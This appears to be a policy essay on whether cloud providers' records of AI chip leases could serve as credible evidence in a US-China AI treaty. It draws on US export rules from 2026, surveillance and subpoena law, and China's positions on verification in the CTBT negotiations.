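# Cloud-provider records as evidence between rival AI powers: reciprocity and credibility

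## What cloud providers record and how the records could reach a treaty body

Cloud providers are companies that rent out computing over a network. This includes artificial intelligence (AI) compute, the computing capacity of the specialised chips that developers own or rent to train and run AI systems. For every large customer, the provider records who signed the contract, how many chips the customer had, in which building and for how many hours, and who paid. Several researchers have suggested that governments could use these records to check one another's conduct under a future agreement on AI, much as nuclear inspectors check a plant's accounts of its uranium.

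The suggestion is politically difficult because a few American companies hold so many of the records. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) puts the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at two thirds of the global cloud market, and the US government can compel all three to hand over information. Because China is the other leading AI power, much of the evidence would be American companies' information about Chinese customers.

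No treaty of this kind exists. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one for the United States and China to lead in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but concede that the political will for it is missing. Using provider records in such a treaty raises three questions. Would China accept evidence from a rival's companies? Could governments make all providers report, including Chinese, European and Gulf ones? And how much weight should the evidence get from the treaty body, the international organisation that would receive it and judge compliance?

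### Renting AI compute

Most AI chips are graphics processors such as Nvidia's H100. Each server, or node, holds several chips, and fast cables join the nodes into a cluster. Training a large model takes thousands of chips working together. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 10,000 would cost more than $300 million, excluding the building and electricity. Many developers rent chips instead of buying them.

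*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of the cloud business from a regulator's point of view. A customer can rent nodes on demand, billed by the second or the hour, or reserve them for days or months. In both cases the customer gets bare machines and runs its own software on them. A lease large enough to interest a treaty body would almost certainly be a reservation under a negotiated contract.

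The largest providers, known as hyperscalers, also use many chips themselves, and a company that trains a model on chips in its own data centre does not lease them. Heim and colleagues want rules to count this internal use too, because otherwise a technology company could avoid the rules by not classifying itself as a customer.

American export rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a law firm's note, gives a ceiling of 21,000 per chip for the exports to China that US officials will now consider case by case. Nvidia's H200 is under that ceiling, at about 15,800. Regulators can add up TPP across a data centre, which makes it a convenient unit for rules about cloud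 providers.

### What a provider knows

Heim and colleagues used cloud providers' privacy policies and conversations with the providers to work out what data they collect. The table summarizes their findings.

| Type of record | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity | Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
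| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly, if at all |
| Cluster monitoring | Power draw, traffic between nodes | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Node monitoring | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| The work itself | Code, training data, settings | No | Does not arise |

Cloud providers meter chips and hours themselves for billing, so their figures for quantity are good. But they rely largely on customers to tell them who they are, which is awkward for a treaty.

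From the quantities a provider can estimate how much calculation a customer could have done. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, give the formula:

total operations = peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. A provider that has not measured it can assume a standard value or infer it from power consumption. Either way, the total is an upper limit on the computation used for any single job, since the customer may have run ten small jobs instead of one large one. A total based only on billed hours may also include time when some of the chips were idle.

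Monitoring data can narrow this down. A large training run keeps thousands of chips steadily busy, produces regular patterns of traffic between nodes and exchanges little data with the outside world. Heim and colleagues describe a set of experiments in which software trained on technical data from more than 3,000 workloads told AI workloads apart across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. They doubt that the result would carry over to a commercial data centre. The experimenters had mostly run the workloads themselves, on a few kinds of hardware, and no customer was trying to hide anything. An error rate of one in twenty is also high when each error could mean a false report to a regulator, and it would be worse if the report led to an accusation against a government.

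### What a provider usually does not know

The largest gap in the records is the purpose of the customer's work. Providers do not look at a customer's code or data without permission, except to keep their systems healthy or when the law compels them. A provider may therefore be fairly sure that a customer has trained a large model without knowing whether the model will answer shoppers' questions or plan air strikes. The provider can ask, and Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing the answer with the customer's known line of business. They rate the effectiveness of that check as low, because a determined buyer can set up or acquire a front company whose business would explain the demand.

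Ownership is nearly as hard to establish. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which have applied to banks for decades, require a business to identify its customers and their owners. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a version for AI compute in which the provider would verify the customer's identity, its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), its key personnel and its stated purpose. A shell company can defeat this check if the corporate registers behind it are incomplete or out of date. When a company buys cloud services through a reseller, the provider's customer is the reseller, and the reseller holds the record of who is using the service. For this reason, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which his successor revoked, sought to make foreign resellers of American cloud services identify their customers.

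A provider's records do not cover compute that the customer gets elsewhere. The customer can spread its work over several providers, each of which sees only a modest account. It may also own chips at home, which do not appear in any foreign provider's records. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to the US Commerce Department, Heim and Egan (2023) point out that a Chinese developer could send many small jobs to rented machines abroad and so free its domestic chips for a large training run. Each foreign record would be accurate, but none would reveal the large run. One provider's records can therefore establish only a minimum for the compute available to a company.

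### Three kinds of evidence

A treaty body would start with declarations in which each government lists the AI compute that it or its companies own or use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) follows this order, with declarations first and then the question of whether compliant activities account for all large-scale computing. How far a declaration can be trusted depends on the evidence available to check it. In the 1990s the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, found discrepancies in North Korea's declarations, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses this case as a model for AI.

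A provider report is a summary of provider records that a company files with a government or an international body under a legal duty. A compelled record is one that a government obtains by legal order or as a condition of a licence, and the government may never have meant it for a treaty body. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* sketches a scheme in which a developer would notify its host government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the provider would verify the notice before releasing the chips.

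States can also monitor one another without permission, using what arms controllers call national technical means. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that Soviet objections to on-site inspection had long obstructed arms control agreements, and that those reached in the early 1970s relied on satellites, overflight photography, seismographs and intelligence-gathering. These tools reveal less about computing. Infrared images can expose an undeclared data centre by its heat, but Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that unilateral methods give one state only the broad shape of another's activities, such as its investment in chips and power, and no reliable detail about the computing itself.

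The difference between provider records and satellite photographs matters most for rented compute. A photograph of a data centre shows nothing about its tenants, but the provider has their contracts on file. If a company runs its own data centre at home, a satellite may be able to photograph the building, but no foreign provider will have any record of it.

### A lease in Malaysia

In a hypothetical case, China belongs to a treaty that requires it to declare all AI compute its companies own or use. A company in Shanghai rents 10,000 AI chips for 90 days in a Malaysian data centre run by a US provider, and China's declaration omits the lease.

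The billing record gives 10,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours, or 21.6 million chip-hours. To get from there to training compute takes an assumption about speed. Suppose each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which is about 40% of the peak speed of an H100. Ninety days contain 7.776 million seconds, so:

10,000 × 7,776,000 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations

The second figure is much less certain than the first, because the same invoice is consistent with different operation counts. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days. At that rate, 10,000 chips would perform about 1.7 × 10^25 in the same time, a little over half the figure above, because their estimate implies less useful work per chip.

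Either would be large by the standard of Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, which would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring from 10^22 upwards. At the assumed speed, the rented cluster would reach 10^22 operations in about 42 minutes and 10^24 in just under three days. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the lease could have covered a run nearly eight times as large. Even that run would have stayed well below the 10^26 operations at which Executive Order 14110 would have required American providers to report a foreign customer's training run, so whether a lease is worth reporting depends heavily on the threshold the drafters choose.

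Since 19 November 2026 the US government has had another way to learn of such a deal. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls within the US Commerce Department, requires a licence when advanced chips go to, or already serve, a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total at one data centre or across linked ones. About 760 H200-class chips reach that level. Ten thousand provide some 158 million TPP, 13 times the threshold.

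The provider in the example would therefore need a licence, and Washington would probably learn of the lease from the application before Beijing had omitted it from any disclosure. This depends on the provider knowing who its customer is, because the rule applies where the parties have "knowledge" of the Chinese connection. The rule also requires due diligence on direct and indirect ownership, but a well-built shell company might still avoid detection. Commercial recommender systems, which pick products or videos for users, are exempt. That exemption depends on the purpose of the work, which is what a provider is least able to see.

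The omission also does not prove bad faith. Beijing may have concealed the lease, but the company may instead have hidden it from Beijing, or Chinese officials may have read the treaty as covering only machines in China.

### From the provider to the treaty body

A record of the Malaysian lease must pass through several parties before it can count as evidence, starting with the customer. The Shanghai company can rent through a reseller or under another name, or split the order among providers. The records would then accurately describe a misleading transaction, without anyone having to tamper with them.

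Avellar and Grunewald describe how a cloud provider might turn its records into a report for export control. The provider would gather allocation logs and billing records, apply the formula for total operations, add up the results for each customer and check them against the total chip-hours it had billed. Twice a year it would file the outcome with BIS or an accredited auditor. Staff could falsify a log, book one customer as three, or choose a low figure for utilisation where nobody had measured it. They could also fail to notice that an account had crossed the reporting threshold, and a provider that had served a Chinese company without a licence would have a strong motive to overlook it. The check against total billing makes it harder to simply delete records, because the customer figures would then fall short of the total. Still, Avellar and Grunewald accept that most of their methods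 rely to some degree on trusting the company that supplies the documents.

The report then goes to the provider's home government, in this example the United States, though Malaysia has jurisdiction over the building and could in principle block access to the machines and their logs. Washington could report the Shanghai lease to the treaty body but withhold similar leases to American companies or companies from friendly states. It could delay the record until a convenient moment in a negotiation, or remove details to protect a trade secret or an intelligence source. It could also change the numbers, and a treaty body that had only a summary would struggle to notice. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that attempts to subvert verification will come from well-resourced states.

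Selective disclosure is probably a more serious danger than alteration. Checking the provider's own books might expose an altered record, but the treaty body cannot tell from a selection of genuine records what was left out. If providers reported directly to the treaty body, their government would have less chance to choose which records to pass on, though the companies would still be subject to its law.

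At the treaty body, analysts would compare the report with China's declaration and decide whether the discrepancy justified an inquiry. They too could misread a record or fail to review it, and the member states overseeing them could stop the matter from going further. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the governing council would begin with two members, the United States and China, so the government that supplied the record and the government it concerned would both have a seat.

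## The case for using US provider records without China's consent

With a seat on the council, China could hold up any finding that rested on an American company's records. One response is for the United States to stop seeking China's agreement. It would collect its cloud providers' records on Chinese customers, compare them with China's declarations, and decide for itself whether China was keeping to the treaty.

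The proposals closest to this position mostly had other aims. Heim and colleagues want cloud providers to identify their largest customers and keep records that regulators can use, chiefly so that governments can oversee the development of powerful models. Heim and Egan were advising the Commerce Department on Chinese developers' ability to rent chips they are not allowed to buy. Avellar and Grunewald designed their twice-yearly provider reports for export control too. These proposals would give Washington much of the information it needed to judge whether China was complying with a treaty, but that judgment requires a higher standard of proof than export control does, because wrongly refusing an export licence loses a company a sale, while wrongly accusing China of cheating could end the treaty.

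### Why Beijing's agreement might not matter

The argument starts with providers' commercial reasons to keep accurate records. Customers complain if they are billed for too many chip-hours, and the provider loses money if it bills for too few. Neither side normally expects a government to compare the invoice with a treaty declaration, so neither has a reason to shape it for that purpose. American courts reason similarly. They usually exclude statements made outside court as hearsay, but they admit routine business records because the business itself depends on them.

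The exception for routine business records has a limit. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to admit a railway's record of its driver's statement about a crash because the statement was mainly useful for litigation, not for running trains. An invoice for chip-hours would easily pass that test. A report that a provider prepares for a regulator using an assumed utilisation figure looks more like the railway's record, so the argument from routine business supports it less well than it supports the invoice.

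The second argument is that verification can serve its purpose without convincing the government under suspicion. Paul Nitze, an American arms control negotiator, gave the Senate a well-known test in 1988, when it was considering the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with the Soviet Union. He said verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. To meet that test, Washington must be confident in its own judgement. It can also take most of the possible responses alone, such as expanding its own computing, tightening export controls or leaving a treaty.

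Provider records are also available quickly. The provider has the contract from the day the customer signs it. A divided treaty body could spend all 90 days of the Shanghai company's lease in Malaysia deciding whether to open an inquiry. If Chinese officials know that Washington can obtain such contracts, they also have less to gain from leaving a lease out of a declaration, whether or not they accept the contracts as evidence.

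### Intelligence orders and criminal investigations

US agencies can obtain a cloud provider's records in several ways, of which Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act probably has the widest reach. In the form Congress renewed in 2024, it lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad and compel American service providers to help. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certify the categories of intelligence they want. A special court reviews the certifications and the procedures for choosing targets, but it does not approve each target. The agencies then send the provider a directive, which the provider must obey or challenge in that court.

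The statute defines providers to include companies that sell computer storage or processing to the public, and a company in Shanghai can be a target. Information about whether China is complying with an AI treaty would very likely count as foreign intelligence.

This kind of collection could obtain messages between the customer's engineers or documents in its account. These might reveal what a model is for, which is the largest gap in billing data. But the government can seldom publish such material without exposing how it got it. Congress must also keep renewing the power, which it extended for only two years in 2024.

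The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act of 2018 requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over records in their possession, custody or control, wherever those records are stored. Congress passed it while the Supreme Court was considering Microsoft's challenge to a US warrant for emails stored in Ireland. In the Malaysian example, the provider could not refuse merely because its billing server was in Kuala Lumpur. With a subpoena, investigators can obtain a customer's name and address, session times, length and type of service, and means of payment, which is much the same information a treaty analyst would want.

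Investigators, however, still need a warrant, court order or subpoena under existing law, because the CLOUD Act did not create a new power to demand records. They can generally get one only as part of a criminal investigation, and China would not commit a crime under American law by leaving a lease out of a treaty declaration. Wilfully breaking US export rules is a crime, so once a lease needs an export licence, leasing without one gives investigators grounds to demand the records.

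Export law also lets BIS subpoena and inspect records, and BIS regulations require companies to keep documents on controlled transactions for five years. Extending export controls to rented chips would therefore give the US government access to more records it could use as evidence about Chinese computing.

### The 2024 proposal for identity checks

None of these powers helps much if the customer gave the provider a false name. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer rules for the American cloud industry. Providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, keep details such as payment methods and IP addresses, and certify their procedures every year. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could assist malicious cyber activity.

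The proposal would have carried out two executive orders, Biden's Order 14110 and an order President Trump signed on January 19, 2021. Trump's order responded to foreign hackers who rent American servers to disguise where their attacks come from. The most general American plan for identifying cloud customers therefore grew out of cybersecurity and was not designed with a treaty in mind.

Commerce had not issued a final rule when Biden left office in January 2025. Trump's revocation of Order 14110 then removed the basis for the reports on AI training, though not for the identity checks. The two rules BIS issued in 2026 were narrower and attached their conditions to the supply of chips.

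### Conditions on chips for China

The earlier of the two, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026), introduced case-by-case review of license applications for certain chips for China and Macau, replacing a presumption of refusal.

To qualify, the recipient of the chips must apply what the Bureau of Industry and Security calls "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The applicant must also list remote users who are in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of those places. A third-party laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States to confirm that the chips perform as the application describes.

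The list of remote users could fill a gap in other provider records because it covers data centres inside China. If a Chinese company buys chips under the January rule and rents them out, BIS receives the names of its expected users.

The names are weaker evidence than an invoice, though. The seller has to rely largely on a Chinese buyer for them, and a list submitted with an application can only describe planned use. It doesn't show the hours of use or who the actual users were. The buyer would keep the KYC records in China, where an American subpoena has little practical force.

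### The rule of November 2026

For years BIS had no clear authority over rented computing. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces the problem to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity over a network. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. A data centre could therefore lawfully rent chips to a company that would have needed a licence to buy them.

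The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to change this. The bill would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items through internet or cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026).

The November rule works without that authority because it applies to the chips. A company needs a licence to export or re-export them, or to transfer them within a foreign country, when it has "knowledge" that they will serve the kind of data centre the rule describes. In export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a company cannot protect itself by not asking.

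A customer's nationality depends on where its ultimate parent company is headquartered, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai firm counts as Chinese, but the Shanghai office of an American firm does not. The same restrictions apply to customers from Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations).

The rule counts linked data centres together towards its threshold of 12 million TPP. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities that operate as a single whole, sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. So an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a customer's work across connected buildings, though a customer might avoid it by renting from several unconnected operators.

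The rule is less clear about how to count separate tenants. The Bureau of Industry and Security's explanation refers to supplying "an entity" in one place and "companies" in another. The difference could decide whether two unrelated Chinese tenants with 400 H200s each put a data centre over the limit.

Newer chips reach the threshold in smaller numbers. The figures in this table follow from Nvidia's published peak speeds.

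| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 2,400 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| B200 | 36,000–40,000 | 300–330 |
| B300 | 54,000–60,000 | 200–220 |

Nvidia sells the B300 in racks of 72, and three of those racks would exceed the limit. That is a small cluster for a leading developer, but large enough to matter under a strict treaty. At the speed assumed for the Malaysian lease, 760 H200s would take about 38 days to pass 10^24 operations, the limit for training runs in Scher and colleagues' draft. A data centre could rent a Chinese company slightly too few chips to fall under this part of the rule and still host a prohibited run if the lease lasted two months. A treaty body that relied on licence applications would not learn of the run.

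The rule covers data centres abroad, which leaves a second gap. A chip that an American provider installs in Virginia has not left the country, so renting it to a Chinese company appears to fall outside the rule. The identity checks that Commerce proposed in 2024 would have applied to that customer.

Within its scope, the rule is hard to avoid on technicalities. US controls often don't apply when American parts make up only a small share of a foreign product's value, but Morrison Foerster notes that this rule has no such exemption. It still covers a server that a foreign manufacturer builds around American chips. A data centre that buys chips for local customers also needs a licence if it later begins renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold, even if its operator had no part in the original export.

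Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November 2026, or until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one face "future export restrictions". The applications would give intelligence analysts a one-off list of large Chinese leases abroad. The list may be incomplete, because operators may worry that applying would give BIS evidence of a past offence. The rule makes assertions about the legality of earlier leases to Chinese companies, though Morrison Foerster considers those assertions contestable.

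A separate part of the rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers the risk of diversion in those five countries higher than normal, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others. Shipments are exempt if the company receiving them, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States and BIS receives certain reports. In the Malaysian example, the US provider could bring in its 10,000 chips without a licence if BIS received those reports, but it would need one to rent them to the Shanghai company.

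### The reports that replace a licence

Regular reports from American companies in five countries could be useful to a treaty body, depending on who files them and what they contain. The Next Web's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips through overseas data centres* (2026) describes the reports as monthly and filed by the exempt American companies. Morrison Foerster says the exporter, re-exporter or transferor must file. That could be a cloud provider moving its own equipment, but it could also be a chip distributor or server manufacturer that has never dealt with the provider's customers.

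If the law firm is right, the reports probably cover chip shipments, giving the type of chip, quantity, destination and recipient. This is an inference from who files the reports and from the licence they replace. Washington could use such monthly figures to keep a running count of the chips in American-owned data centres in Malaysia. The count would show the maximum computing those data centres could rent out, but not who rented it or for how many hours, so it could not reveal that China had omitted a particular lease.

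According to *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (Ardent, 2026), the exemption for commercial recommender systems also depends on reporting, and covers only computing that serves no other purpose. These reports may come closer, but they would have to concern Chinese customers and what they were doing with the chips. They would also depend on the customer's description of its work.

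The licence files probably contain better evidence. To decide an application, BIS has to know who the customer is, who owns it and roughly how much computing it wants. BIS can also attach conditions to a licence. If it required a provider to report each Chinese tenant's metered hours every month, it would have something close to the reports a treaty would need, without negotiating with China.

### Enforcement records as treaty evidence

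Washington openly gathers these records to deny computing to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes that the new restrictions "will undermine" the ability of companies from the listed countries to obtain advanced computing remotely. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), presents the rule as a way to stop circumvention through data centres in third countries. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and further export controls. Chinese officials would have good reason to regard the resulting files as enforcement records.

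Apart from the problem of trust, honest declarations would be risky for the leases that are hardest to find by other means, unless Washington agreed not to use the declarations for export enforcement. If China declared the Malaysian lease to comply with the treaty, and the provider had no licence, American investigators would learn the date, the place and the names of both parties. The provider could then face prosecution, and the Shanghai company could lose its chips.

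The evidence may also persuade few governments other than the US government. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 keeps licence applications and required reports from the public unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing them is in the national interest, so other states would see the records that the Secretary chose to release. Records collected under section 702 would be even harder to share.

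The INF Treaty dispute illustrates how keeping evidence secret can delay agreement that a violation occurred. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a prohibited missile but kept most of its evidence secret, and Russia denied the charge. The NATO allies had more reason than most to believe the United States and better access to its intelligence, yet they formally endorsed the finding only in December 2018, eight months before the United States left the treaty.

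Defenders of the unilateral approach can answer that states have acted on secret national evidence for as long as they have had arms control. Each side verified compliance with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty using its own satellites and other national technical means, and neither had to submit its photographs to an international body. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government said for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space. The United States pressed its complaint anyway, and in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation.

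A government can also use secret evidence quietly. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where they could privately raise doubts about each other's compliance. An American official could ask a Chinese counterpart about a 90-day lease in Malaysia without producing the invoice. If the company had hidden the lease from Beijing, or officials had misread the treaty, China could correct its declaration with little embarrassment.

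This is a good answer for Washington's own decisions, but a weaker defence of provider records in particular, because the Soviet Union had accepted satellite monitoring. The ABM Treaty prohibited each side from interfering with the other's national technical means, and both had satellites. China has made no such promise about American providers' records, and it holds few comparable records about American developers. The Soviet authorities also eventually let American congressmen visit the Krasnoyarsk radar, a very large building, whereas a lease that ended months ago leaves little to inspect.

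Provider records are also easier to avoid than satellites. The Soviet Union could not move its missile fields out of view of American satellites, but a Chinese developer can switch to a provider outside the reach of American law. The November rule already gives it a reason to switch, and each public accusation based on a provider's records would give it another. Washington would probably get the most from the records by using them rarely and in private, which would leave the treaty body with very little to judge.

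## China's case against evidence gathered by a rival

If Washington brought a record of the Shanghai company's lease to the treaty body, China would probably first argue that the body should not consider it. Chinese officials have argued since the 1990s about what evidence one state may use against another, mostly over nuclear weapons. China's ministries have discussed rented AI chips mainly as a trade issue. None of those statements deals with cloud records as treaty evidence, so China's view of such records has to be inferred.

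### Chinese doctrine on verification

*Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), a report by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs for the treaty's review conference, supports verification of disarmament under certain conditions. Verification must respect "balance, non-discrimination and non-proliferation", and governments should design it for a specific treaty instead of looking for a universal template. Transparency should be voluntary and increase step by step, as each country's security allows. American files on Chinese cloud customers would fail most of these conditions, because one government collects them under its own law, for export control, before any AI treaty exists.

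The ministry also explains why China will not join nuclear disarmament talks with the United States and Russia. China considers the request unfair because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs, and it wants them to cut first. China could make the same argument about AI compute, where the United States is ahead, and ask American companies to disclose their own use before anyone examines Chinese leases.

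China's arms control white paper of November 2025 extends this thinking to newer fields, including military AI, and calls for rule-making centred on the United Nations. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, calls for respect for national sovereignty and opposes unilateral coercive measures that disrupt AI supply chains. It also supports discussions at the UN about an international institution for AI. In July 2025 China went further and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

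Together, these texts describe a world of legally equal states in which none may impose its law on companies abroad. An impartial multilateral body could check compliance under rules that all members had accepted, but a rival government could not appoint itself to do so.

### The dispute over national technical means

China defended this position at length while negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in Geneva from January 1994 to August 1996. According to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a 1998 report by the Chinese analyst Zou Yunhua, the treaty was the first important multilateral disarmament treaty that China helped negotiate from beginning to end.

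The treaty bans all nuclear explosions. Its negotiators designed an International Monitoring System to detect them, with 321 stations that record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and the atmosphere, and radioactive particles in the air. All members can see the data. A member that suspects a test can request an on-site inspection, and the negotiators disagreed over whether it could base that request on evidence from its own national technical means.

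*Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009), a history of the nuclear test-ban negotiations, reports that the American ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, had instructions to get all nationally gathered information admitted, including intercepted communications and reports from human sources. American officials pointed to Iraq, which had built up a nuclear weapons programme while international inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Russia accepted some national data but wanted to exclude intercepts and human sources, which it regarded as espionage.

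China wanted to exclude all such evidence. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, called national technical means "inherently selective, arbitrary and subjective". He accepted that states could develop them for use within their own sovereignty, but opposed using the results to start an inspection elsewhere. He also complained about false American intelligence and about a country with a "self-assumed mandate" as the world's police.

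China could cite the 1993 search of the *Yin He*, a Chinese ship, as an example of a powerful state acting on secret information that turned out to be wrong. The United States suspected that the ship was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. US military personnel, with Saudi help, boarded the ship and detained it in the Saudi port of Dammam from 26 August to 4 September, but found no such chemicals.

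China also objected on grounds of equality, since few countries owned advanced satellites or large sensor networks. For the first two years of the talks, the non-aligned states largely agreed with China that the treaty should not legitimise a form of verification available only to a privileged few. Some of them later became interested in having the treaty organisation screen national data, and Johnson suggests that China hardened its public position in September 1995 partly to keep their support.

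China proposed adding satellites, and detectors for the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, to the international system, so it did not object to satellites as such. Peter Marshall, who coordinated the technical talks on monitoring, calculated that an 18-satellite option would add $2.7 billion to the cost. China replied that sensors on 45 of the commercial satellites Motorola was planning could do the job for about $50 million. The final system had no satellites, although the treaty commits members to examine both satellite and electromagnetic-pulse monitoring.

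This proposal is good evidence that China cared about who controlled the data. It also served China's interests, since it would have given every member an advantage close to America's. China was less keen on some other sensors. It argued that detectors for noble gases, such as radioactive xenon, were unnecessary for detecting atmospheric tests, although those gases are among the best signs of an underground test.

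### Inspections under Article IV

France suggested a compromise under which an inspection based on data from the international system would go ahead unless the treaty's Executive Council voted to stop it, while one based on national evidence would need a vote in favour.

The negotiators did not adopt that distinction. Article IV, as reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), allows a request to rest on data from the international system, on "relevant technical information" from national technical means, or on both. States must obtain the national information in line with "generally recognized principles of international law", which include respect for sovereignty. Johnson writes that the negotiators understood this phrase to exclude espionage, but Article IV does not mention espionage.

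China therefore lost the argument over admissibility, and the United States could request an inspection in China based only on its own satellite data. The voting rule protected China instead.

Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch chairman of the talks, had proposed that a simple majority of the 51-member Executive Council, or 26 votes, could approve an inspection. China wanted two thirds, or 34 votes, and said it could not sign the treaty otherwise. China and the United States then negotiated directly and settled on 30. According to Johnson, Beijing had counted the seats and decided that 30 was the lowest number at which the United States and its allies would have to persuade other countries.

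The treaty gives ten seats to North America and Western Europe and seven to Eastern Europe. Even if all 17 of those members voted for an inspection, they would need 13 more votes from Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. Any 22 members can prevent an inspection by voting against it or abstaining.

The accused state also has a right to be heard. The treaty organisation's Director-General must ask it for an explanation, which it has 72 hours to give. The council decides within 96 hours of receiving the inspection request, and both the accuser and the accused may join the discussion but not vote. If the council approves, inspectors must arrive within six days of the inspection request. The inspected state then has 48 hours to comment on their draft report, and the Director-General attaches those comments to the final version.

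If a state makes a frivolous or abusive request, the council can charge it for the preparations, suspend its right to request inspections, or suspend its right to sit on the council.

### China's declaration on signing

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) on 24 September 1996, the day it opened for signature, and added a declaration. Overheid.nl's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, reproduces the text. In its third point, China supports verification that follows the treaty's provisions but opposes any "abuse of verification rights", which in its view includes spying and the use of human sources. China's concern is that other states would use verification to violate its sovereignty and harm its security.

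The declaration cannot change China's obligations, because the treaty does not allow reservations to its articles. It is milder than Iran's declaration of the same day, which called for phasing out national technical means as the international system developed. China objected to espionage and human intelligence but not to satellites. Still, the declaration gives China a ground for rejecting particular evidence later, since the accusing state would have to show that none of it came from a spy.

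Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty. Because it is not in force, no government has been able to request an inspection under it, and China has never had to accept losing a vote on one.

China has nevertheless helped to build the monitoring system. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs writes that China has been the second-largest contributor to the treaty's budget since 2020. China committed to building 11 monitoring stations and a laboratory, and had completed all but one station by April 2026. Progress was slow, and the treaty organisation certified the Kunming station only in August 2025, almost 29 years after China signed. China also owns and operates the stations on its territory, under the organisation's authority. Its participation shows that it will supply data about itself under common rules, but is weaker evidence that it would accept data collected by a rival.

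### Response to the November rule

The US Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to chips on 16 November 2026, and two Chinese ministries responded the next day. *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports what the commerce ministry said. A spokesperson accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security, abusing export controls and interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries. The spokesperson also said the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents and threatened semiconductor supply chains. The ministry said China wanted to settle the matter through consultation but would take countermeasures if Washington persisted.

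Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" is China's usual term for applying American law to conduct outside the United States.

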